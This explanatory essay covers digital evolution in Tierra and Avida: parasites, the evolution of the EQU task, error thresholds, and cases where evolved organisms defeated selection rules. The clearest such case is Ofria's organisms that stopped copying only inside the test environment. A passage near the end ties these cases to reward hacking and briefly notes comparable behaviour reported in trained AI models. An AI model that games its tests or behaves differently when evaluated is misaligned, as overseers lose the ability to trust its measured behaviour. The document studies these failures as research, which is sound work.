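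In the classic version, a predator protects weaker competitors by eating the strongest one. It isn't obvious how that would work here, because 0045aaa does not damage the host whose code it runs. Ray described only one run of each kind, and a parasite that only slowed the losers' decline could have given the same count at 30 million instructions. The result shows that parasites can change which hosts survive, but it is weak evidence that they preserve diversity in the long term. Zaman, Devangam and Ofria studied that question in Avida in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*.

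In a longer run with mutation, parasites briefly had nearly the opposite effect. Ray (1995), in *Evolution and Entropy*, measured diversity over a billion executed instructions as −Σ p log p, where p is each genotype's share of the population. The measure is zero when there is only one genotype and rises as more genotypes share the soup more evenly. Diversity generally rose slowly, but it dropped suddenly several times. These drops coincided with new genotypes that spread very quickly and pushed others out, and nothing outside the population caused them.

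Ten genotypes reached at least 20% of the population during the run, and nine of them were parasites. The most successful, 0023abg, reached 34%. Diversity fell furthest when parasites returned after an absence. It usually recovered about as quickly as it had fallen, as the successful genotype produced new variants.

The two results do not contradict each other. In the first experiment, neither the hosts nor the parasite Ray added could evolve, and the scarcity of hosts limited the parasite's numbers. During the long run, new parasites got past defences that had kept parasites out, so they suddenly had many hosts. The measures also differ, since one counts lengths and the other depends on how evenly genotypes share the soup.

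According to *Evolution and Entropy*, parasites in the same run disappeared when hosts evolved defences. They came back when a new parasite got past those defences, or when the hosts had lost them while evolving without parasites. These losses make sense if a defence uses processor time even when there are no parasites to stop.

### What made parasites possible

A parasite like 0045aaa can evolve only if a processor can find and run another organism's code. Tierra's templates allow this because they do not specify whose code they refer to. The code must also work for the parasite. Ray had written the copying procedure as a separate routine that copies whatever the registers indicate and then returns to the caller, so it worked as well for parasites as for their hosts.

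Carrying one's own copying code must also be a disadvantage. The disadvantage is large when the slicer favours small organisms and slight when its setting is neutral. Ray explored ecology in detail only in communities that favoured small organisms, where parasites were numerous, so his results give little indication of how common parasites would be under a neutral setting.

Finally, a host must be within the parasite's search limit. A soup full of ancestors has about one organism for every 160 instructions of memory, so a limit of 200 to 400 instructions reaches only about one to three neighbours on each side. Ray's population cycles are direct evidence for this condition, since parasites died when they found no host within the limit. He did not test the other conditions separately, for example by running the same soup with a rule against executing a neighbour's code.

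*Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson, 2017) uses thought experiments to argue that parasites must emerge among simple replicators and persist, because a state without parasites is unstable. *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* (2018) notes that they invariably emerge in computer simulations of evolving replicators. Parasites repeatedly returned in Tierra, which fits this view. But the argument applies only to replicators that can use one another's means of copying. The timetables in a school's genetic algorithm, for example, contain no copying code, so they could not become parasites of this kind.

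### Whether Ray programmed them

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray wrote that Tierra's ecological interactions "are not programmed into the system". He also wrote that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions are possible, including those between parasites and hosts. Both statements are true, but the first can only mean that the interactions were not programmed directly.

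The whole sequence depends on Ray's decision to let organisms execute each other's code. The parasite 0045aaa runs a host's copying procedure, the hyperparasite 0080gai gets a parasite's processor to run its code, 0061acg uses the end of its neighbour, and the cheater 0027aab catches a processor on its way between two organisms. The rule against writing to other organisms had an equally large effect, because it ruled out any predator that kills by overwriting its prey.

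Ray happened to give the ancestor's copying procedure and the end of its genome templates that differ in one instruction, so a single bit flip could produce the first parasite. He had not planned for the ancestor to evolve in any particular direction.

Ray wrote no code for parasitism, but someone reading Tierra's rules could have predicted that one organism might run another's copying procedure. Predicting 0080gai would have been much harder, because it has 19 changes from the ancestor and benefits from replacing a visitor's registers only if parasites have already evolved. Ray learned how 0080gai worked by examining its code after it evolved, but he could not fully explain 0051aao even after examining its code.

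## How Avida rewards tasks, and how complex functions evolved in it

Tierra's parasites ran code in a neighbour's memory. This is impossible in Avida's standard set-up, because every organism has its own memory and processor and cannot read, change or execute another's code. Avida therefore loses most of the ecology that Ray found, but its organisms are easier to measure because their copying speed does not depend on neighbouring code. O'Neill (2003) reports in *Digital Evolution* that Adami wanted a system for experiments, comparable to the bacteria that the microbiologist Richard Lenski was studying.

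Another change, which Adami considered more important, lets organisms in Avida earn processor time by computing. In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke trace the idea to 1992, when Adami was still working with Tierra. To get organisms to add two numbers, for example, he monitored their inputs and outputs and gave an organism extra processor time if an output was the sum of two inputs. If the bonus exceeded the time the calculation took, the organism could spend the rest on copying itself. Organisms evolved to do some simple tasks this way, but Tierra proved too limiting for such experiments, and work on Avida began the next year.

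### Copying and merit

The Avida world is a grid of cells, each with room for one organism. A genome is a loop of instructions, usually drawn from a set of 26. As in Tierra, every sequence of instructions is legal, and jumps use templates instead of numeric addresses. In the version that Ofria and Wilke describe, an organism reproduces in four steps:

1. It extends its own memory to make room for an offspring.
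2. A loop copies the genome into the new space, one instruction at a time. Occasionally the copy instruction writes a random instruction instead of the right one.
3. The organism executes a divide instruction, which cuts off the new part. This fails if, for example, the organism has filled less than half of the offspring's memory.
4. Avida gives the offspring a processor and puts it in a cell, killing any organism already there. The parent starts again from the beginning of its genome.

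Avida needs no reaper because offspring replace existing organisms. When each offspring replaces a random neighbour, about half of all organisms die before reproducing.

The scheduler gives each organism processor time in proportion to a number called its merit. In the best-known experiment, merit was the genome's length multiplied by all the task rewards the organism had earned. Its expected rate of reproduction was therefore:

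fitness = (genome length × product of rewards) ÷ instructions executed per offspring

The formula includes genome length to cancel the advantage of having less to copy, as Ray could do in Tierra by setting the slicer power to 1. The ancestor in that experiment had 50 instructions and executed 189 to produce an offspring. If a mutation cut the 189 to 150, the organism would reproduce 26% faster. This advantage is called implicit fitness because no one wrote a rule to reward it. If a mutation let the organism perform a task worth a factor of 2, it would run twice as fast because the experimenters had set that reward in a table. The table works much like a fitness function, except that organisms must still copy themselves.

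### The task EQU

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues asked whether random mutation and selection can produce a feature that needs many parts working together, such as the eye, which was Darwin's example. They studied a task called EQU, short for "equals".

An organism reads in 32-bit strings and writes one out. To perform EQU, it must write a 1 wherever two input strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. With four-bit strings, the inputs 1100 and 1010 would give 1001. If one of the 32 bits is wrong, the organism gets no reward for EQU.

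Only one of the 26 instructions performs logic. It computes NAND ("not and"), which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU takes at least five NAND operations. For inputs A and B, one way to do it is:

1. P = A NAND B
2. Q = A NAND P
3. R = B NAND P
4. S = Q NAND R, which is 1 where A and B differ
5. S NAND S, which is 1 where A and B are equal

The organism also needs instructions to read the inputs, move intermediate results and write the answer. The shortest program for EQU that the team could write had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

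The experimenters rewarded nine tasks. The reward was 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of NAND operations that can perform the task.

| Task | Output bit is 1 when | NAND operations | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
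| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | they differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | they are equal | 5 | 32 |

An organism can earn each reward once in its life. The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine tasks runs 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as fast as an otherwise identical one that performs none.

### How often EQU evolved

Every population started with 3,600 copies of the ancestor, enough to fill the grid. Fifteen of the ancestor's 50 instructions copied the genome and the other 35 did nothing. No single mutation could enable the ancestor to perform even the simplest task. The copy instruction made an error once in every 400 instructions copied, and each offspring had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The ancestor's offspring therefore had 0.225 mutations on average. The runs lasted about 15,900 of the ancestor's generations.

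EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In those populations, the first organism to perform EQU was between 51 and 721 steps from the ancestor, counting only the generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. That organism's parent already performed at least four of the simpler tasks, and typically seven.

The team then ran 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None of them evolved it, even though they tried more genotypes on average than the populations that could earn all nine rewards (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). They tried more because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations faster.

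*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* (Nelson and Sanford, 2011) helps explain this failure. The paper describes 20 populations run without rewards. Seven of the nine tasks still arose by chance in most runs, but they stayed rare. AND_N, for instance, appeared in every run but peaked at an average of 11 organisms out of 3,600. XOR and EQU never appeared. Mutation kept producing the simpler tasks, but without rewards, selection did not keep them long enough for anything to build on them.

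Lenski and colleagues also removed the rewards for one or two simpler tasks at a time, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved at least once in every combination and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% under the full scale. This gap may be partly due to chance. In *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*, Walker (2012) ran 200 populations with the full scale in a later version of Avida, and EQU evolved in 67 of them, also about 34%.

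### One lineage, step by step

Avida records every birth, so the team could reconstruct the complete ancestry of the most common genotype at the end of one run. Its line of descent had 344 steps, and EQU appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

Fifteen of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these damaged the copying process, and the next mutation in the line undid the harm. The other, at step 110, destroyed the ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype, yet the next step produced EQU.

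Step 110 might have come just before such a valuable mutation by chance, without contributing to it. To check, the team reversed step 110 in the genome of the first organism that performed EQU. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the harmful mutation had been necessary. Losing NAND had halved the organism's reward. The EQU mutation then multiplied the reward by 32 but also destroyed AND, which was worth a factor of 4. Going by the rewards alone, the two steps together made the lineage four times as fast.

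The first EQU organism had 60 instructions. The team replaced each in turn with an instruction that does nothing, and 35 of these replacements destroyed EQU. Of those 35 instructions, eight came from the ancestor and 27 had evolved, 26 of them before any organism in the line performed EQU. Simpler tasks also depended on 22 of the 35. A single mutation had therefore completed a mechanism whose other parts were already there, many of them because they were useful for other tasks.

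In 5 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the step just before it was harmful, and in 3 of those EQU depended on that step. In *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) found this less surprising than it might seem. Avida's organisms reproduce without sex, so a harmful mutation stays with any good one that follows it. Mutations are also frequent. If a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction s, it lasts about 1/s generations. If a second mutation that turns it into an advantage arises at rate μ₂, such pairs become established at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s, compared with about μ₁ for a mutation that is useful by itself.

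In this experiment, the chance that a particular instruction mutates into another particular one is 0.0025/25, or 0.0001 per copy. If the first mutation halves fitness, a given pair of mutations becomes established about 5,000 times less often than a given useful single mutation. If the first mutation reduces fitness by 3%, the pair becomes established about 300 times less often. Some of the many possible pairs can still become established in a population at those rates. Mutation rates at each gene are much lower in most living things, and Barton and Zuidema thought that such pairs would rarely matter in them, though they mention some biological examples.

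The effect goes beyond this one task within Avida. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013) compares normal populations with ones in which the experimenters disallowed harmful mutations. The normal populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations led to improvements that the other populations could not reach.

### The staircase objection

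The rewards rise with difficulty, from 2 for NOT to 32 for EQU, and critics argued that this made the result inevitable. *Evolving Complex Stuff* (The Panda's Thumb, 2004) reports that William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, complained that the experimenters had built the result into the initial conditions. Nelson and Sanford mention that this kind of reward scheme was later called "stair step active information". The biologist Francisco Ayala, who did not oppose evolution, told O'Neill that "computers can give you only what you put in".

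Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that, in evolutionary theory, complex features arise from simpler ones that were already useful, so an experiment on the theory has to include useful simpler features. They also pointed out that no particular step was essential. For each simpler task, there was at least one population among the 23 in which the parent of the first EQU organism did not perform it. EQU could also evolve when any one or two of these tasks went unrewarded.

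This answers the charge that the experimenters laid out a path. They specified which outputs would earn a reward but not how to compute them, and the populations found many different programs. The experiment did not test the wide range between removing two rewards and removing all eight, so it doesn't show that EQU would have evolved with far fewer rewarded steps. Barton and Zuidema, who were sympathetic to the work, wrote that the evolution of EQU depended on a series of fit steps that the reward system allowed. Lenski similarly told O'Neill that the environment must favour some of the transitional forms, though not all.

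The critics and the experimenters agree about what happened when the simpler rewards were missing, but disagree about whether comparable steps exist in nature. Avida can't settle that question because the experimenters set its steps in a table of rewards, so evidence about real eyes or enzymes has to come from biology.

The size of the rewards is a separate problem. The smallest one doubles an organism's speed, and Nelson and Sanford point out that single mutations in nature very rarely have such large effects. When they gave all nine tasks the same bonus, no task spread by selection at 7.5% or less, and an average of 5.8 tasks did at 25%. However, their organisms had about 0.85 mutations per offspring, almost four times as many as the ancestor's offspring in the 2003 experiment. Frequent mutations keep breaking the code for a task, so the task needs a larger bonus to spread. The threshold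 may therefore be lower at lower mutation rates, but the 2003 result does depend on rewards much larger than those usually found in nature.

### When rewards depend on other organisms

In the 2003 experiment, a task earned the same reward no matter how many organisms performed it. Paul Rainey, who studies evolution in bacteria, complained to O'Neill that Avida lacked the constantly changing interactions that drive selection in his test tubes.

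Walker later linked each task to a limited resource, so that the reward for a task fell when many organisms were performing it. EQU then evolved in more than 80% of 200 populations, compared with 34% when resources were unlimited. This is partly because a mutation that adds one task often removes another, and the loss matters less when many organisms perform the lost task and have used up most of its resource. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU in the 2003 experiments, the mutation that produced it also removed the organism's ability to perform at least one other task.

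Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, added parasites to Avida. Tierra's parasites had evolved from free-living organisms, but *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that this can't happen in Avida, so experimenters have to introduce them. An Avida parasite carries its own copying code but can't obtain processor time from the environment. In this experiment, a parasite took 80% of its host's processor time, and could infect a host only if the two had at least one task in common.

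A host had to perform at least one of the nine tasks to get the resources it needed to reproduce, but harder tasks earned no more resources than easier ones. All the hosts and parasites could perform NOT at the start. After 500,000 updates (in one update the average organism executes 30 instructions), EQU had evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

An arms race alone doesn't explain why hosts evolved to perform harder tasks, because a harder task gives no general protection in Avida. A host that performs only EQU is safe from parasites that lack EQU and vulnerable to those that have it, and the same is true of NOT. Hosts could have switched between two easy tasks forever. Zaman and colleagues argue that the parasites prevented this by keeping a kind of memory. Individual parasites came to perform four or five tasks, including ones that few hosts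 still used, while most hosts performed only one. Hosts therefore couldn't escape by going back to an old task, and the tasks that parasites had not yet acquired were mostly the harder ones.

The team tested this explanation in several ways. They measured a population's complexity by the number of NAND operations in each host's hardest task, whereas Adami elsewhere used information about the environment. When they removed the parasites halfway through, hosts ended up with simpler tasks than those that kept their parasites. They also replaced the populations with a single host and a single parasite that adapted in turn for 50 rounds, so there was no diverse parasite population to preserve old abilities. These hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites.

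Two other experiments kept the parasites diverse but stopped them from evolving in response to the hosts. The first fixed the mix of parasite genotypes as it had been halfway through an earlier run, and the second repeated the changes in the mix from the earlier run. In both, hosts evolved harder tasks than hosts without parasites did, but not as hard as when the parasites could respond. The first experiment is more convincing because only 3 of its 49 host populations drove their parasites extinct. In the second, 30 did, so many hosts spent part of the run without parasites.

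These results weaken the staircase objection without removing it. Hosts gained nothing extra for harder tasks, so the pressure to evolve them came from the parasites and changed as the parasites did. But each simple task still earned the full reward, so hosts could survive on simple tasks while evolving towards EQU. The experimenters also chose to make parasites infect hosts through tasks. A different rule for infection might have pushed the hosts towards something other than harder logic.

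Parasites also changed what mutations did to their hosts. The team tested every possible single-instruction replacement in the most common host genotype from each population. Mutations that swapped one task for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. A clear difference remained when the team compared pairs of hosts with identical tasks, so the harder tasks performed by hosts that evolved with parasites do not explain it. Selection can't favour a genome for what its future mutations will do. More likely, lineages whose offspring often switched tasks were the ones that kept escaping infection.

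## When organisms defeat the experimenter's selection rule

In the 2003 Avida experiment, the researchers rewarded organisms for behavior they hoped to see. In another project, Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop a population from improving in one way, but it improved anyway. Lehman and colleagues include the case in their collection of anecdotes.

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve when mutations are frequent. A lineage can do well because it performs tasks and therefore copies itself faster, or because mutations do less damage to its genome. He wanted to study only resistance to mutations, so he had to keep copying speed from rising. Removing the task rewards would not have been enough, since an organism can also speed up by executing fewer instructions per copy.

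### A test with fixed inputs

Ofria set up Avida to filter mutants in four steps:

1. Whenever a mutation occurs, the system pauses.
2. It measures how fast the mutant copies itself in a test environment, separate from the population.
3. If the mutant copies itself faster than its parent, the system deletes it.
4. Otherwise the mutant stays in the population.

Harmful and neutral mutations could still accumulate under this rule, but copying rates should never have risen. They stayed constant at first and then began to climb.

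Ofria eventually found that he had been giving organisms the same inputs in every test, while inputs in the population varied at random. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they read the test's inputs. A mutant that didn't copy itself during the test did not appear faster than its parent, so it passed. Back in the population, where the inputs were different, it copied itself at full speed. Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead" in front of what amounted to a predator.

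Mutation and selection are enough to explain the behaviour without any planning by the organisms. Lehman and colleagues do not describe the organisms' code, so this is only a plausible route. Suppose a mutation makes an organism stop copying when it reads the numbers used in the test. Those numbers almost never come up in the population, so the mutation does the organism almost no harm. It also brings no benefit until a later mutation speeds up copying. The filter then deletes other organisms that gain the same speed, but not this one.

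The filter may even have protected the trait. If the system also measured parents in the test environment, a parent that stopped copying itself there would have had a replication rate of zero. Any offspring that lost the trait would have copied itself during the test, so the system would have counted it as faster than its parent and killed it.

Ofria could have added a rule against mutants that did not copy at all in the test. That would have caught these organisms, but others could have evolved to copy slowly during the test instead of stopping.

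### A test with random inputs

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism could, for instance, perform a task only when one of its inputs was odd. If it performed the task half the time, it had a 50% chance of skipping it during the test and passing.

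A gain in speed can outweigh a 50% risk of death, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an ordinary organism makes one copy of itself per round, and performing a task doubles its speed, so that it makes two. A mutant that performs the task half the time makes 1.5 copies per round on average. Counting the original organism, ordinary lines multiply by 2 each round and the mutant's line by 2.5, as long as there is room. The mutant's line therefore grows by a factor of 2.5/2 = 1.25 per round relative to an ordinary one.

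The test halves the mutant's expected numbers once, at the start. After t rounds, the expected size of its line relative to an ordinary line is:

½ × 1.25ᵗ

This comes to 0.98 after three rounds, 1.22 after four, 4.7 after ten and 43 after twenty. It keeps growing because the test halves it only once, while the advantage multiplies it every round.

These are averages, and a particular mutant either dies in the test or survives and multiplies. But the same mutation can occur many times in a large population, and only one of the mutants has to pass. If ten are tested and each has a 50% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (½)¹⁰, or 99.9%.

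A stricter one-off test only delays the result. If a mutant had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, the expected size of its line would still overtake that of an ordinary line after 31 rounds, though many more mutants would have to arise before one passed.

If the system tested every offspring and deleted half of those in the mutant's line, the line would multiply by only 1.75 per round and lose to the ordinary organisms. But Ofria's system tested only offspring with new mutations, so exact copies of a successful mutant inherited its advantage without being tested. If one offspring in five had a new mutation and half of those failed the test, the line would still multiply by 2.35.

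### Tracking each lineage

Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking copying rates along each lineage. While the population was running, the system deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The system now applied the rule to an organism's copying in the population, so behaving differently in a test no longer helped. The comparison with ancestors probably mattered too. The old rule compared an organism only with its parent, so if it missed one faster mutant, that mutant's offspring could copy themselves just as fast without breaking the rule. Under the new rule, those offspring were still compared with the slower ancestors that came before the mutant.

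Under this rule, a lineage could last only if it did not copy faster, which was what Ofria wanted. He could enforce the rule because Avida's software controls every processor and records every birth, and because he cared about copying speed itself. An experimenter who wants to exclude a trait that is hard to measure has to rely on an indirect sign of it, and organisms may evolve to lose the sign while keeping the trait.

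### Flawed scores, bugs and evaded filters

Lehman and colleagues group Ofria's case with fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, but their collection has clearer examples. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved into a long pole with a heavy head, which fell over and swung its foot into the air. They scored almost ten times better than earlier creatures. In both cases the software correctly measured what Krcah had specified, but creatures could score well without jumping.

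A bug is a different problem, because the software then fails to do what its designer specified. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He was right to give better scores for lower forces on the plane and pilot, but the simulator calculated those forces wrongly. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. According to Lehman and colleagues, these solutions applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no force and gave a perfect score.

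Ofria's filter failed because the organisms behaved differently in the test than they did in the population. Copying rate was the right thing to measure, and the software measured it correctly.

This difference affects how an experimenter can discover the problem. Krcah noticed the falling poles by watching them, and Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at evolved solutions regularly. But watching Ofria's organisms in the test environment would have been misleading, because that was the one place where they didn't copy themselves.

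Repeating the same inputs was arguably a badly designed test. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune made a similar mistake when they evolved neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. They always alternated food and poison, so the networks evolved to ignore the objects and eat after poison and abstain after food. The problem disappeared when the researchers randomised the order.

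Randomising the inputs did not solve Ofria's problem because his organisms gained from copying faster in the population, whatever the test recorded. Any remaining way past the test therefore still gave them an advantage. The networks reproduced according to their scores, so once the pattern was gone they could gain only by learning. A timetable in a school's genetic algorithm could exploit a flaw in its score, but it could not evade the score as Ofria's organisms evaded the test, because the score alone determines whether the program copies it.

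The line between a flawed score and a bug is less clear. In one program-repair experiment, the scoring code compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. Either the scoring rule or the code that implemented it could be blamed. Ofria's organisms could not have done this, because an Avida organism can't write outside its own memory. Lehman and colleagues connect flawed scores with reward hacking, the AI safety term for a system getting a high reward without doing what its designers intended. Researchers have since reported comparable behaviour in trained AI models and in agents that rewrite their own code.

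Selection can also fail when there is no test to evade, because penalising a trait removes it only if mutation can produce viable offspring without it. In a system called Aevol, researchers evolved organisms that secreted a molecule that helped all their neighbours. At first, secreting it reduced an organism's fitness only slightly. When the researchers increased this penalty, most populations quickly stopped making the molecule, but a few kept secreting it, even when the researchers repeated this stage many times from the same starting population. In those organisms, the genes for secretion often shared a stretch of the genome with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion usually damaged metabolism too.

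### How strong the evidence is

Lehman and colleagues asked digital-evolution researchers for stories through mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors. Many of the stories were old by then, and whether a result was surprising depends on what the researchers say they had expected.

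Such a collection can't show how often evolution surprises researchers, because nobody counted the experiments in which it did what they intended. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". They may be right, since researchers usually fix the flaw, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, so the literature probably underreports these cases. A selection of the best stories has the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, though the results would still depend on self-reports.

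The collection is also weak evidence of how easily researchers can repair such failures. Ellefsen's group needed one change, Ofria needed three attempts, and William Punch never succeeded. Punch was helping physicists look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his evolutionary search first put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their model, the search produced a result that violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

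Ofria's case is less well documented than some of the others. Lehman and colleagues do not report how many populations he ran, how much copying rates rose, or how long the organisms took to get past each version of the test. The Aevol researchers, by contrast, repeated their experiment many times and traced the result to particular genes. Still, if the account of Ofria's experiment is accurate, it shows that a population can evolve past a filter. The general argument, that a test is taken once while an advantage compounds, does not depend on anyone's memory of the experiment. It does assume that suitable mutations occur, and how often they do will differ from system to system.

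### Whose criteria decide

Ray argued that self-copying organisms would not stay within an experimenter's intentions, because whatever does the copying determines the fitness function. In a genetic algorithm the surrounding program does the copying, but in Tierra the organisms do it themselves. Ray wrote in *Tierra* that the ability to replicate was the only clearly defined criterion imposed on the system.

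Ray used the example of algae living before there were any herbivores to illustrate how the criteria for success can change. Their success depends largely on how efficiently they turn light and nutrients into new cells. If one variant starts to engulf other algae, its success also depends on how well it catches and digests them, and the others benefit from traits that keep them from being eaten. Ray thought the same thing happened in Tierra once parasites evolved and resistance to them became an advantage.

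Ray took his terms from Peter Cariani, who had written about robots. Cariani counts something as emergent when a system changes so much that an observer's model of it no longer predicts what it does. The change can be in the system's computations, in what its symbols refer to, or in the criteria that control selection. Ray's example of a change in what a symbol refers to came from a Tierra run in which organisms evolved that had no template at their end. They measured the distance from their beginning to a template in the middle and doubled it to get their size. That template now marked the centre of the organism.

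Ray considered new selection criteria the hardest kind of change to achieve, and he believed that Tierra had achieved it. He quoted Cariani's warning that devices able to develop new criteria "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes" because their criteria might well diverge from ours. Such freedom is a defect in a device built to do a job, but Ray wanted his organisms to have it because he hoped they would find ways of exploiting one another that nobody would think of.

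No organism in Tierra evaluates anything, although Ray's wording suggests otherwise. An organism's "criteria" are only a description of what leads to more descendants. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, finds that the theory behind systems like Tierra usually leaves out some of what creative evolution requires. He stresses the design of the environment and of the interactions between individuals, both of which the experimenter largely determines.

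Ofria's case suggests that Cariani's warning also applies to systems that develop no new criteria. Fast copying was an advantage in Avida from the start, and the experimenters set the task rewards that increased it. Ofria's filter worked against that advantage without removing it, so every organism that got past the filter benefited.

An explicit score doesn't give the experimenter full control over what spreads either. In early experiments that bred computer programs by score, the programs kept growing until they were very slow to run. Lehman and colleagues explain that much of the programs' code did nothing and could be deleted without affecting how they behaved. This code did not improve a program's score, but it made random changes less likely to hit the parts that mattered. Programs with more of it had more offspring that worked as well as they did, so the code spread.

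## Copying errors and what they allow to evolve

Evolution needs some copying errors, but most errors that have any effect are harmful, and a lineage dies out if too many of its offspring are damaged. Researchers set the error rate in Tierra and Avida, so they can measure both how errors enable evolution and how they cause lineages to die out.

### The chance of an exact copy

Copy fidelity is the share of an organism's offspring that are exact copies of it. Suppose the copy of each instruction is wrong with probability u, whatever happens to the others. The first instruction is then right with probability 1 − u, the first two with probability (1 − u)², and a whole genome of L instructions with probability:

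F = (1 − u)ᴸ

In *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, Ofria, Adami and Collier multiply F by an organism's number of offspring per unit of time to get the rate at which it produces exact copies. When u is small, F depends almost entirely on uL, the average number of errors per copy, so doubling the length of a genome reduces fidelity about as much as doubling the error rate.

At the two ends of Tierra's usual range of error rates, the formula gives these shares of exact copies:

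| Genome length | One error per 2,500 | One error per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (the ancestor) | 97% | 92% |
| 400 | 85% | 67% |
| 800 | 73% | 45% |
| 1,400 | 57% | 25% |

Tierra's background mutations do further damage. While the organisms in a full soup each copy themselves once, the system executes about 300,000 instructions and flips about 30 random bits. The number of flips stays roughly the same when genomes grow, because there are fewer organisms but each takes longer to copy. But a longer genome has more bits that can be flipped, so the ancestor gets about 0.04 hits in that time and an organism of 800 instructions gets about 0.4.

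### Two communities that died

In Ray's long runs with a neutral size setting, genomes grew about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. Two communities died out soon after their most common genome length rose from around 400 to between 700 and 1,400. In one of them, only a few organisms could still reproduce at the end, and their offspring were sterile. Ray suggested that the genomes had "melted". A third community died abruptly when he raised the mutation rate to a high level.

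Low copy fidelity is not always fatal. Other communities of long organisms went through chaotic periods in which no genotype produced exact copies, and at the worst times offspring differed in length from their parents. These communities eventually stabilized. An organism that makes three copies of itself, with 45% of them exact, still leaves 1.35 exact copies on average, and some of the altered copies may work too.

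One way to work out how much error a genome can tolerate is to compare it with its own mutants. Suppose it reproduces σ times as fast as they do, and mutations almost never restore the original. It then makes exact copies at σF times the rate at which the mutants multiply. If σF is less than 1, the mutants outgrow it and it disappears, even though it is the fastest replicator in the population. It therefore lasts only if:

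L < ln σ / u (approximately)

With one error per 1,000 instructions, selection can preserve a genome of up to about 690 instructions if it reproduces twice as fast as its mutants. A tenfold advantage raises the limit to only about 2,300. For a genome of a given length, the highest error rate at which selection can still preserve it is called the error threshold. Above that rate, the population loses the information in the genome, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, point out that whether a threshold exists depends on how mutations affect reproduction.

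The threshold limits how much code selection can maintain, but a rich environment favours more code. Ofria and colleagues put the same 20-instruction ancestor into Avida environments that rewarded 0, 10 or 78 tasks. Genomes grew longer in the environments that rewarded more tasks, even though longer genomes contain more errors.

A population can survive an error catastrophe, because the mutants that take over can still reproduce. Ray's communities died out completely, which looks more like mutational meltdown, in which harmful errors build up faster than selection removes them. When organisms reproduce without sex, the least damaged version of a genome can disappear by chance, and later mutations rarely restore it. As these losses add up, organisms leave fewer viable offspring. If the population then shrinks, chance losses become more frequent, which speeds up the decline. Sniegowski (2017)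 notes that large populations and beneficial mutations can slow or even stop this process.

As genomes grew longer in Tierra, populations became smaller and copying became less accurate. The usual soup had room for about 375 ancestors but only about 20 to 40 organisms of 700 to 1,400 instructions. A meltdown is therefore plausible, but Ray described only two such cases and did not report a comparison in which he lowered the mutation rate as genomes grew.

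### Harmless errors

An offspring does not have to be an exact copy to be as good as its parent. If a share ν of errors makes no difference to reproduction, Ofria and colleagues calculate the chance of an offspring with no harmful errors as:

(1 − u + νu)ᴸ

The ancestor in the 2003 EQU experiment had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing, and each instruction had a one in 400 chance of being miscopied. By the first formula, 88% of its copies have no errors. If every change to the 35 idle instructions is harmless, ν is 0.7, and 96% of copies have no harmful errors.

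The idle instructions do not protect the organism, though. Without them it would have 15 instructions, and the chance of copying those correctly is also 96%. When each instruction has its own chance of error, extra code adds as many errors as it absorbs. If every offspring instead gets a fixed number of changes regardless of its length, extra code can shield the working parts, as it did in the programs that grew when researchers bred them by score.

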